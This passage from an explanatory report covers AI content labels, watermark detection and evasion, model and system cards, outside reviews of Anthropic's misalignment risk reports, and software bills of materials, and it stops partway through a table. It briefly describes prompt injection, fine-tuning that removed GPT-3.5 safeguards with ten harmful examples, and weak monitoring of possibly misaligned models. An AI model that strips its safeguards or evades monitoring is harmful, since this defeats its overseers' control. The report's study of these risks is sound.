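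A label can make a false claim more credible. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* reports a study in which labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. One suggested explanation is that some readers think of machines as factual.

### Do unlabelled pictures gain credibility?

In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that when fact-checkers put warnings on some false headlines, readers were more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. They called this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

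AI labels can have a similar effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 12 posts, six of them with AI pictures, to 877 Instagram users in Germany. Two groups saw labels on three of the six, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", and a control group saw none. Participants then judged whether the pictured events had happened.

| | Change in perceived authenticity |
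|---|---|
| AI pictures labelled "AI-generated" | −0.27 standard deviations |
| AI pictures labelled "Misleading" | −0.28 standard deviations |
| Unlabelled pictures, for people who saw labels on others | +0.057 standard deviations |

The two wordings had practically the same effect, so participants probably treated either label as a general warning without thinking about what it said.

Some increase in trust in unlabelled pictures is justified. Half of the pictures in the experiment were real, but six of the nine unlabelled pictures were real. A participant who knew this should have raised the probability that an unlabelled picture was real from 50 to 67 percent. Participants' ratings rose by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, though nobody had told them these proportions.

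Users go wrong when they trust the wrong pictures or conclude that the caption is true. When Pawelczyk and colleagues looked at real and AI pictures separately, the gain was clear only for real ones, though the study was too small to establish that the gain differed between the two. The false captions on human-made pictures in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues are more worrying, because even an accurate AI label would not warn people about them.

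Labels also affect what creators disclose. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their AI use were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. One creator interviewed for LeeYouk used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout and didn't mention it, partly because they feared viewers would assume the whole post was AI-made. If honest creators avoid labels for such reasons, fewer AI-assisted pictures will carry one, and a missing label becomes weaker evidence that a picture is human-made.

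LeeYouk's alternative lets creators show which region they changed, how and why. In a trial with 15 creators and 15 viewers, viewers used this information to judge posts. Those who viewed the disclosure favourably did not always trust what the picture showed. This caution is reasonable, and few viewers show it when they see a plain label. The trial was too small to show whether millions of people scrolling quickly would behave the same way.

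### Content Credentials and doubts about real pictures

A credential on a news photograph is meant to have the opposite effect from an AI label, by giving readers a reason to trust the picture. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, tested this with 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Each person saw previews of six news articles. The space under the picture held nothing, a Content Credentials logo, a short record of the picture's source, or a full record that included its editing history. The credentials made the pictures seem more credible and increased trust in the news outlet.

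Project Reynir (2025), a Norwegian project that helps newsrooms sign their content, commissioned the research. It also cites a BBC study in which credentials raised trust among people who didn't normally use the BBC. A medium amount of detail worked as well as a large amount.

These studies measured trust rather than accuracy. Trattner and colleagues left out AI-generated pictures, so participants had no fakes to reject. The researchers also filled in some missing details and used placeholder text for the edits. Participants could not tell, and a forger's credential would look just as reassuring. A 2023 experiment they cite did include manipulated content. Provenance labels helped people detect it but also reduced their trust in some credible sources.

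Real pictures do need some help. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a genuine agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many of those who saw the genuine photograph believed it was synthetic. People who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and their opinion of its quality was lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was real. Labels did little to correct the mistake. (The experiment assigned the pictures but not the beliefs, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its photographs.)

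Politicians and others who want to deny real evidence can exploit these doubts. LeeYouk calls this the liar's dividend. Because everyone knows that AI can fabricate a scene, someone caught on camera can say that the recording "looks like AI". The lack of an AI mark is a weak reply, since a careful forger's recording would lack one too. By the calculation above, it would lower a sceptic's estimate that the recording is AI-generated only from 30 to 24 percent. A valid signature from a trustworthy camera or newsroom is much better evidence.

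### Which uses can bear the errors?

How accurate a mark needs to be depends on what happens when it is wrong.

| Use | If a mark misleads | If a mark is missed | What the mark can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing a student | An innocent student may be punished | A cheat goes unnoticed | A conversation, not a verdict |
| Evidence in court | An innocent person may lose the case | The court needs other evidence | One piece of evidence, with a known error rate and an expert to explain it |
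| A newsroom signing its footage | A fake passes as the newsroom's own | Viewers have to check another way | A strong claim about who published it |
| Filtering training data | A useful document is lost | An AI document stays in | Automatic removal |
| Measuring AI content on a platform | The total is slightly too high | The total is too low | An estimate, if the share of misses is known |

If 1,000 of a university's 10,000 essays are AI-written, a detector that catches half of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human-written essays will flag 500 AI essays and 90 human ones. About 15 percent of the accused students would be innocent. A threshold like Kirchenbauer and colleagues' z = 4 would reduce the expected number of innocent students accused to less than one, but it would miss more AI essays.

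A stricter threshold does not protect a student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had a chatbot translate it. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Those detectors were classifiers rather than watermark detectors, but people writing in a second language have more reason to use AI for translation and polishing, so they may face accusations even when a detector correctly identifies AI text. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. A student's drafts and her ability to explain her argument are better evidence of authorship than any detector result.

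People can also misread a detector's results. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes a hypothetical professor who learns that an essay has a 68 percent likelihood of containing AI text and concludes too confidently that the student cheated. Watermark detectors usually calculate a p-value instead, which is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. A p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that the student is 99 percent likely to be guilty. To calculate the probability of guilt, the professor would also need to know how common AI essays are and how often the detector catches them.

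Courts are better equipped for such evidence. Susser and colleagues point out that lawyers can explain a watermark, experts can dispute it and a judge can oversee the process, whereas a plagiarism hearing may have none of these safeguards. They also warn that courts sometimes give forensic evidence too much weight. For now, the unstable error rates in Tamim and Khan's forensic study are a serious obstacle to using text watermarks as evidence, and Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on Content Credentials in legal cases. A mark's usefulness also depends on what it is meant to prove. Evidence that a picture passed through a particular company's generator may be what a copyright lawyer needs, but similar evidence about a threatening letter wouldn't prove who sent it.

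A newsroom that signs its own footage is in a stronger position because it controls which footage is signed. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, the Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026) discusses a provenance summit held in Tokyo in October and the wartime disinformation facing Ukraine's public broadcaster. 小寺 argues that C2PA's practical task is now to sign real content rather than expose fakes.

Suppose fake clips with a broadcaster's logo are as common on social media as genuine ones, and the broadcaster signs everything. If half of its signatures survive sharing, a missing signature raises the probability that a clip is fake from 50 to 67 percent. If 98 percent survive, the probability rises to 98 percent. 小寺 recommends that broadcasters measure how many credentials survive their own workflow, sign at the moment of filming, use an identity that belongs to the organisation, check what their publishing system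 keeps, and require C2PA support when they buy equipment. Most of this remains to be done, because specialist news-editing software generally lacks C2PA support and the credential must also survive the broadcast signal to reach a television.

Signing can let viewers reliably check whether the broadcaster published the clip. This is valuable in a war, when a fake bulletin might announce a surrender or an evacuation.

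Filtering training data needs the least certainty. An AI developer with 10 million web documents might want to remove those that AI wrote. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it would lose at most 100,000 human documents, and nobody would be accused of anything. Any AI documents it missed would leave it no worse off than without the filter. But the developer would need access to its competitors' detectors, and the filter would discard human work that AI had translated. If this removed most of the available research from certain countries, the model would learn less about those countries.

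### Watermarks for monitoring whole populations

Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI content a platform or university has than to judging individual items. They compare this with testing wastewater, which lets epidemiologists follow a disease through a town without testing each resident.

Watermarks have a statistical advantage here because weak signals add up across many texts. Suppose a website has 1,000 comments of 40 tokens each, and AI wrote 100 of them with a green-list watermark that makes 65 percent of the tokens green. An average AI comment has 26 green tokens and scores 1.9, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would miss nearly all of them. But the 40,000 tokens together should contain about 20,600 green ones, compared with the 20,000 expected without a watermark, which gives a score of 6. The website's operator could be confident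 that AI wrote some of the comments but couldn't tell which ones.

Pooling also magnifies small biases. If 51 percent of the tokens in ordinary comments on the site were green, the extra green tokens would look like 60 more AI comments. An analyst could check for this by running the detector on comments from before chatbots existed.

With a detector that gives yes-or-no answers, the platform can correct its count for both kinds of error:

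share of AI content = (m − f) / (s − f)

Here m is the share of items with a detected mark. In the invented feed, m is 8.17 percent, f is 0.1 percent and s is 27 percent, so the formula gives the correct answer, 30 percent. The platform doesn't have to know which seven of the 817 marked pictures were false positives.

To estimate the share of AI pictures in its feed from the share with marks, the platform has to know s, the fraction of AI pictures that carry a detectable mark. Susser and colleagues write that watermark detection is largely calibrated by construction, because the same protocol controls both how the mark is added and how it is detected. This is true of fresh output from a marked model, but it doesn't show how many people use unmarked models or how many marks get lost. If AI pictures rose from 30 to 40 percent of the feed while s fell from 0.27 to 0.20, because many people had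 switched to an unmarked generator, the platform would still find marks on about 8 percent of pictures.

Susser and colleagues acknowledge these blind spots and offer several answers. A few large companies supply most AI output, so marks from those companies alone would cover much of it. Removing millions of watermarks takes effort, even if removing one may be easy. And if a platform measures only totals and punishes nobody, individual users have little reason to remove marks.

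The last answer is convincing for ordinary users but less so for people who profit from volume. Susser and colleagues note that fraudsters have already used synthetic music to divert royalties from human artists on streaming services. These fraudsters would want to avoid all detection, and a single operation can upload a great many songs. The wastewater comparison fails here because a content farm can choose a model that adds no watermark, while residents can't easily keep their waste out of the sewer.

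Selective evasion can distort an estimate of how many essays AI wrote. At a second hypothetical university, AI wrote 2,000 of the 10,000 essays. Students did nothing to disguise 1,500 of these, and the detector finds 90 percent of them. Students paraphrased the other 500, and the detector finds 5 percent of those. Ignoring false positives, that makes 1,375 detections. If the university assumes that the detector always finds 90 percent, it will estimate that AI wrote about 15 percent of the essays, when the true figure is 20 percent.

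The next year, the university starts disciplining students whose essays carry a watermark. AI use stays the same, but 1,000 of the open users now paraphrase. The detector finds only 525 essays and the estimate falls to 6 percent, so the university would probably conclude that its policy had reduced AI use.

This example supports Susser and colleagues' view that evasion is more likely when people use watermarks to police single items. It also means that an institution can't safely use the same detector to police single items and to estimate a total. A university that wants a reliable total has to promise not to identify individual students, and the students have to believe that promise.

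Even then, the university would need another way to estimate what the detector misses. It could run an anonymous survey, or ask volunteers to write some essays with AI and disguise them as they normally would. A platform could post marked test items and count how many its own systems still recognise. Outside researchers would also need a representative sample of the content, which usually only the platform can provide. Susser and colleagues therefore expect monitoring to work best where the host wants to know what is being missed.

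Without such checks, the count still gives a minimum. The platform in the first example could accurately report that AI tools had generated or processed at least 8 percent of its pictures, but it would have no basis for saying that the other 92 percent came from people.

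## Do model cards tell downstream users how risky a model is?

The pharmacist can learn from a mark which system translated the dosage leaflet, but not how often that system gets a dose wrong. The usual place to look for that error rate is the model card that the system's developer publishes.

### From two pages to three hundred

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people could compare models on fairness and ethics as well as accuracy. A card was meant to be a page or two long. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains its nine sections, which cover the model's basic details, intended use, factors that may affect its performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

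Mitchell and colleagues asked for separate results for each relevant group of people, and for combinations such as older women, rather than one overall score. One of their two sample cards covered a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its smile detections were wrong more often for older men than for other groups. A company building a camera that waits for everyone to smile could use this result in its design.

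A smile detector only detects smiles, but a chatbot translates, writes code and answers medical questions, and it can go wrong differently in each task. People can also use it to do harm. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the 2019 template has room for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests and risk assessments. Laboratories filled the gap with system cards, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4 in March 2023, which cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. System cards have since become much longer, and Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog.

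### One card, part by part

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released the successors to those models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with one system card for both. They are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and anyone can use it. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the card in order.

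The card begins with a summary of how Anthropic trained the model, and outsiders can check very little of it. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the June versions' parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. Missing training data also makes test scores harder to interpret, because a model may have seen the test questions during training. Open-weight models don't solve this problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

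The second part covers catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and the automation of AI research. One of its measures is AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Readers can't recompute AECI, though they can look up the public index, and the two names are easy to confuse. Anthropic had to revise the wording of its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to distinguish them. This part also includes a report on the model's capabilities by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so it doesn't rely entirely on the developer's own claims.

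The next part is an update on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Mowshowitz calls this update a "delta", meaning it reports changes since an earlier assessment, so a reader who wants the full argument also needs that assessment.

The remaining safety chapters cover cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse, and the safety of agents, including their resistance to prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Outsiders can test some of this because anyone with an account can attack Fable. Most can't attack Mythos, so they can't see how the model behaves without Fable's extra safeguards.

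The pharmacist can also run a test. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, so translating 500 leaflets, at 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output each, would cost about $48. Paying a qualified translator to check the translations would cost far more, but the pharmacy would then know the error rate for its own leaflets, which no general-purpose model card can provide.

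Cards also contain mistakes. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after two days, in part because some figures named Mythos instead of Fable. Anthropic lists such changes at the front of each card, which is good practice, but anyone who cites a card should note the version's date.

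### What the counts show

Most models have much less detailed documentation than Claude. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A user worried about risk would look first at limitations and evaluation.

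Even a completed limitations section might contain little information. About 30 percent of these sections discussed limits of the data, and 27 percent discussed limits of the model. About 12 percent contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production", but among the 100 most popular models the share was 89 percent. A disclaimer may protect the developer legally, but users can't learn from it how often the model fails or on what.

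Developers still seem to describe how they built a model more often than the uses it is unsuitable for. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a check of 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Only about 60 percent mentioned unsuitable uses, and fewer than 20 percent explained in detail how far people can interpret the model's behaviour. The sample is too small and too deliberately varied to show a trend since 2024.

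The large companies are no better on average. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, and the average score was about 41.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

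The average in 2024 was 58. Part of the fall may come from new questions and new companies, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But some companies stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still finished near the top.

Wan and colleagues found that companies run many tests on their main models but often give too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score 100 by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

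Some developers publish model cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4 that summer. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. People who used these models in their first weeks had no card to inform their decision.

Cards from different companies are also hard to compare because each company decides which risks to discuss. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* checked whether companies' reports covered the risk that misalignment might spread among copies of a model while people are using it. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model combined its evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control, but didn't mention such spread. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos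 did discuss it, and Redwood Research considered the analysis largely good, but the report's overall assessment didn't refer to that analysis.

### Legal duties, and who sees the results

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. A voluntary code, separate from the one on marking, gives them a standard form for doing so. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report by the time they release a new model. Much of the most detailed information these laws require goes to officials or business customers.

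| Document | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU information for companies that build on a model | Those companies |
| EU summary of training content | Everyone |
| EU safety report on the most powerful models | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| California transparency report | Everyone, with redactions |
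| California summary of risks from a developer's own use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

A company that builds a translation service on someone else's model is therefore entitled to more information than the pharmacist who uses the service. Journalists and ordinary readers get only the public documents.

California's law also covers only a narrow range of risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A translation error that harms one patient is far below that threshold. The law also excludes capable models trained with 10^26 computing operations or fewer. It does require developers to describe what they have redacted and why, and it forbids materially false statements about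 catastrophic risk.

Early signatories of the EU's code scored slightly higher in the transparency index than other companies. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to signatories disclosing more about how people may use their models, so they did not disclose much more about risk.

### Outside review of a developer's claims

A published risk assessment can still be wrong, and few readers could judge one unaided. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the damage if misalignment did occur. Anthropic lists several ways the argument could fail, such as models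 recognising tests more often than it believes.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were convincing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

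A finding of low risk that rests on a model's limited capabilities needs rechecking for every stronger model. The report covered models up to July 2026, and Anthropic has released two upgrades since. A user who remembers only "METR agreed that the risk was low" might wrongly apply that finding to a newer model.

Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who carefully read all 186 public pages would therefore have come away too reassured about the monitoring.

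METR (2026) had also reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low. It accepted the conclusion but didn't think the report adequately supported it. Earlier in the spring, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) relied partly on the fact that people had already used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available on the day of release, when a buyer may have to decide whether to use the model.

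People disagree about how far to trust METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

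Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, but did neither, although the verdict was unflattering. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. This counts against the idea that METR simply tells the company what it wants to hear. But the review was lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and a company that allows one critical review could still block the next.

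With more access, METR looked much more deeply at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published two documents in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is independent enough, but they still can't check the evidence.

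A more basic obstacle, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra adds that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. "Low" risk has no agreed definition to test against, unlike the 750 stamp on a gold ring, which means 75% gold, so two honest reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a company's claim is true.

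### From an output back to its card

Even if model cards were complete and the reviews fully independent, a person with a piece of AI output would still have to find the right card. A Content Credential need not name the model or its version, and a SynthID result may point to a company but not to a specific model.

Model versions change quickly. Anthropic published cards for its most capable models on April 7, June 9, September 1 and November 9, 2026. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a model that the company replaced ten weeks later. A report written with Claude in the summer may still be in use at Christmas, but a reader who looks up "Claude Fable" will probably find the November card first.

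The product name doesn't always identify the model either. In June, Fable 5 sent many biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, under rules so broad that Mowshowitz sometimes found them comical. A nurse who asked Fable a question about a virus might have received an answer from Opus, which has its own card and test results. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic updated the model's card to describe another safeguard, which switches people using Claude to develop advanced AI to an Opus model. In its comparison of models, Mozilla notes that Fable 5's score belongs to the whole system, including fallbacks.

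Other companies' changes take the output further from the card:

- Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can undo safety training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke down the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They found that even harmless examples could weaken them.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Each parent may have a card, but the tests in those cards don't cover the combination.
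- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the service. A pharmacy chain might tell its chatbot to answer in under 50 words, and the chatbot might then leave out a warning that it would otherwise have included.

The person who sees the output usually can't tell whether any of this has happened. Signed model files and AI bills of materials could record which models a model was derived from, but the new version would still need its own tests.

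Finally, a card describes a model's average behavior over many outputs. Suppose a card reports errors in 2 percent of translated statements. In the tests, 90 percent of the statements came from ordinary prose and had an error rate of 0.5 percent, while 10 percent came from dosage tables and had an error rate of 15.5 percent. The average is correct, but the risk for a statement in a dosage table is almost eight times as high. Reporting results separately, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, would reveal this only if the developer had thought to separate dosage tables from prose.

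The risk of an error also grows with the length of the output. If each statement has a 2 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a leaflet with 40 statements has a 55 percent chance of containing at least one error.

Rare failures are harder still to estimate. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A chatbot that gives a million answers a day could therefore fail 3,000 times a day even though its model card reports no failures.

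### Do cards change what people do?

A model card can be useful even if it doesn't establish how risky each output is. Writing one may force a developer to look for problems, and critics can hold the developer to the published claims. Buyers can also use cards to compare products before choosing one.

There is some evidence for the first benefit. Anthropic's Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and the disclosure led it to revise its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Without a public report, outsiders might never have heard about the gap. Outside pressure can also lead a whole industry to disclose more, at least for a while. Before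 the 2024 transparency index, its researchers asked companies for reports, and those that responded disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions, but scores later fell.

The evidence on buyers is mixed. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models whose cards were sparse or missing, and downloads tended to rise afterwards. This suggests that people notice documentation, but a download doesn't show that they read about the limitations or chose a safer model. A well-written card might just have made the model look more professional.

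Business customers seem to have more influence. The three companies at the top of the transparency index all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found such companies considerably more open than those that sell to consumers. A hospital buying a translation system can refuse to sign the contract until it sees test results for dosage leaflets. The patient who takes the leaflet home has no contract with the developer and may not know that a model translated it.

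## What does the uptake of software bills of materials suggest?

Governments have tried before to make origin records a routine part of digital security. Since 2021 the US government has promoted software bills of materials (SBOMs), machine-readable lists of a program's components. There is now evidence on whether companies make SBOMs, whether they are accurate and whether anyone reads them.

### The question an SBOM answers

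Most programs contain a lot of code that their developers took from elsewhere. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular JavaScript projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing open-source code, have 1,143 components on average. The developers chose only about a tenth of these directly, and the rest were included because other components depend on them.

In simplified form, an SBOM entry for one component of an invented hospital booking program might look like this:

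```
component:    log4j-core
version:      2.14.1
producer:     Apache Software Foundation
identifier:   pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1
required by:  AppointmentDesk 3.2
```

Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record what they are doing. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text, sometimes just by typing the line into a search box. Security teams then had to find out which of their products contained Log4j. Often nobody knew, because it was bundled inside other software. A hospital with 400 programs had to search its servers or write to each supplier. With an SBOM for every program, it could have searched 400 files for "log4j-core" in minutes.

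### From a US order to an EU law

The US government had acted before Log4j. In 2020 Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, which many federal agencies used. Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), followed on May 12 and called for guidance under which suppliers would give buyers an SBOM for each product or publish it online. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, set out the minimum contents of an SBOM, including seven data fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, another identifier, its relationship to other components, the list's author and a timestamp.

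The next federal purchasing rule, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in September 2022, required agencies to obtain a statement from each software supplier that it followed secure development practices. A standard form for the statement arrived in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Agencies could choose whether to ask for an SBOM as well, so the US never required SBOMs across the whole government.

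OMB withdrew the rule on January 23, 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Steve Lipner, who directs the industry group SAFECode, disagreed, writing in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group had not found the statement especially burdensome and was mainly concerned that the rule covered too few practices.

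The form is now optional, and agencies still choose whether to request SBOMs, as Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) advises agencies that want an SBOM for a cloud service to ask for a list of what is actually running. Some buyers do require SBOMs. For example, contractors interested in Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme, will have to prepare detailed ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

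Meanwhile the technical guidance became more demanding. On July 29, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, most of them foreign agencies, replaced NTIA's list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which has 17 data fields. The new fields include a hash of each component, its licence and the digital signature of whoever made the SBOM. The 2021 version covered only top-level components, while the new one covers components at every level, though it creates no legal duty.

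The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, and it applies in full from December 2027. *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, summarises the duties. Manufacturers must make a software bill of materials (SBOM) for every product with digital elements that they sell in the EU, in a common machine-readable format, and keep it up to date. It must cover at least the top-level components. Market surveillance authorities can demand to see it, but manufacturers don't have to publish it or give it to customers.

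### Who makes SBOMs, and who reads them

In *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Williams and Migues (2025) used interviews with 61 practitioners, held in 2022 and 2023, to score nine companies on 73 tasks. All nine were already working on supply chain security. Scores ran from 0 for not started to 1 for fully implemented, in steps of 0.25. Delivering SBOMs averaged 0.19. Using SBOMs averaged 0.03, which implies that one company had taken the first step and the other eight had not started. The same companies averaged 0.97 for using automated scanning tools, so they weren't neglecting security in general.

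Production has since grown much more than use. ENISA surveyed 334 organisations at the end of 2025:

| What the organisation reported | Share |
|---|---|
| It has begun adopting SBOMs | 78% |
| It has partly or fully automated making an SBOM for each release | 74% |
| It has partly or fully automated handling vulnerabilities with SBOMs | 51% |
| Its supplier contracts always require SBOMs | 10% |
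| It has closed the gap between making SBOMs and using them | 7% |
| It always receives an SBOM with commercial software it buys | 2% |

About two-thirds of the respondents were large organisations, and the Cyber Resilience Act directly affects more than 80 percent of them all, so software companies in general are probably further behind. In *Cloudsmith survey finds SBOM gaps before cyber law*, Knowles (2026) reports that only 25 percent of engineering teams surveyed by Cloudsmith, which sells tools for managing software components, automatically made and verified an SBOM for every build.

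Many open-source projects also generate SBOMs without publishing them. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) cites a study of GitHub in which only 46 percent of the projects that used SBOM tools published the result.

In ENISA's survey, 78 percent of respondents rarely or never received a software bill of materials with commercial software, but few had made one a fixed condition of purchase. These documents also seldom reach procurement staff, who could set that condition. Respondents named security and development teams as the main readers, while only 5 percent named procurement.

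Interviews suggest other reasons. Williams and Migues found that practitioners may still see SBOMs as compliance "checkboxes" that nobody strictly enforces. They cite an earlier study in which Xia and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners, surveyed 65 more, and also found little use of SBOMs and a need for better tools. *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025) describes interviews in which developers wanted incentives to make the lists, agreement on their contents, a way to verify them and control over which parts they share. Suppliers have a weak incentive because they pay to make the lists while their customers get most of the benefit, and attackers or competitors may use the lists to learn what is inside the product.

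### Lists that disagree

A reader who opens an SBOM may find it incomplete. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected the SBOMs that GitHub generated for 10,000 popular projects in ten programming languages. All of them lacked the supplier's name, so none met NTIA's 2021 minimum. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same field empty in the output of three other tools. Part of the problem was that "supplier" could mean either the organisation that wrote a component or the site that distributed it. CISA has replaced the term with "component producer".

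For someone looking for Log4j, missing versions matter more. Only 41 percent of the Java projects had an SBOM that gave a version for every top-level component. Without the version, a vulnerability database returns every flaw recorded for any version. In an example from Bhuiyan and colleagues, a search for version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a common Python component, returned two flaws, while a search without a version returned six. GitHub's tool also omits everything beneath a component whose version it hasn't identified, so Log4j might not appear at all.

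To see how complete the lists were, Bhuiyan and colleagues worked out the true components of 200 projects in each of three languages. They then measured the share that each tool found:

| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
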